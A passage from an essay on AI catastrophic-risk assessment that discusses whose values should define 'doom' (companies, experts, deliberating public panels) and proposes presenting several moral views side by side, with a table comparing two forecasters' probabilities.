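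### Who should supply the values

At present, the organisation that writes an assessment usually also supplies the values. Anthropic says its risk reports will explain whether it believes the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. It also plans to have outside experts review the reports, but they would be reviewing a judgement the company had already made about benefits and harms that mostly fall on other people. OpenAI has gone further by publishing a value judgement about AI control. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company wrote in an essay that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Someone with this view would give benevolent AI rule a high badness score, yet that future falls outside OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

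Physicists faced the same question when they assessed whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One team calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million and found this reassuring. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that, with six billion people alive at the time, this bound allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Physics cannot settle whether an experiment is worth that risk. The paper objects that the acceptable risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratories chose to consult, which might not match general opinion.

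AI experts have thought about unfamiliar futures for longer than most people, which should make their scores more consistent. But they aren't a representative group, and knowing how AI works doesn't make someone an authority on whether humanity should survive. They also disagree with each other about values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that experts differed over which organisations are responsible for preventing harm, and attributed this largely to differences in norms that more data wouldn't resolve.

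The public has a better claim to decide, since everyone would have to live with the result. But people's quick answers are a poor guide, because the extinction experiments showed that a short reminder can easily change them. It would be better to choose people at random, give them several days with the descriptions and with advocates of opposing views, and ask for their scores only at the end. This would be slow and expensive, but values change more slowly than forecasts about AI, so an assessor could reuse the scores for several years.

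The last option is to present several moral views side by side without choosing between them. The table uses A's and B's forecasts and adds a moral view that neither holds, under which doom means that humans are gone.

| What counts as doom | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Humans no longer decide | 70% | 40% |
| Humans are gone | 45% | 20% |
| Nobody is left to experience anything | 25% | 10% |

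On each of these views, the risk is about twice as high under A's forecast as under B's, so readers can see that A is the more pessimistic forecaster before they decide what they value. However, B's forecast combined with the strictest view gives a higher risk than A's combined with the most permissive one.

This seems the best approach for a scientific assessment. Surveys of the public and of experts could then show how many people hold each view, and a government would have to say which one it was acting on. The assessors would still have to choose which views to include, and some of those with a stake in the result, such as future generations and the AI systems that might replace humanity, can't answer a survey. The table can include a view that gives their interests full weight, even if few respondents hold it.
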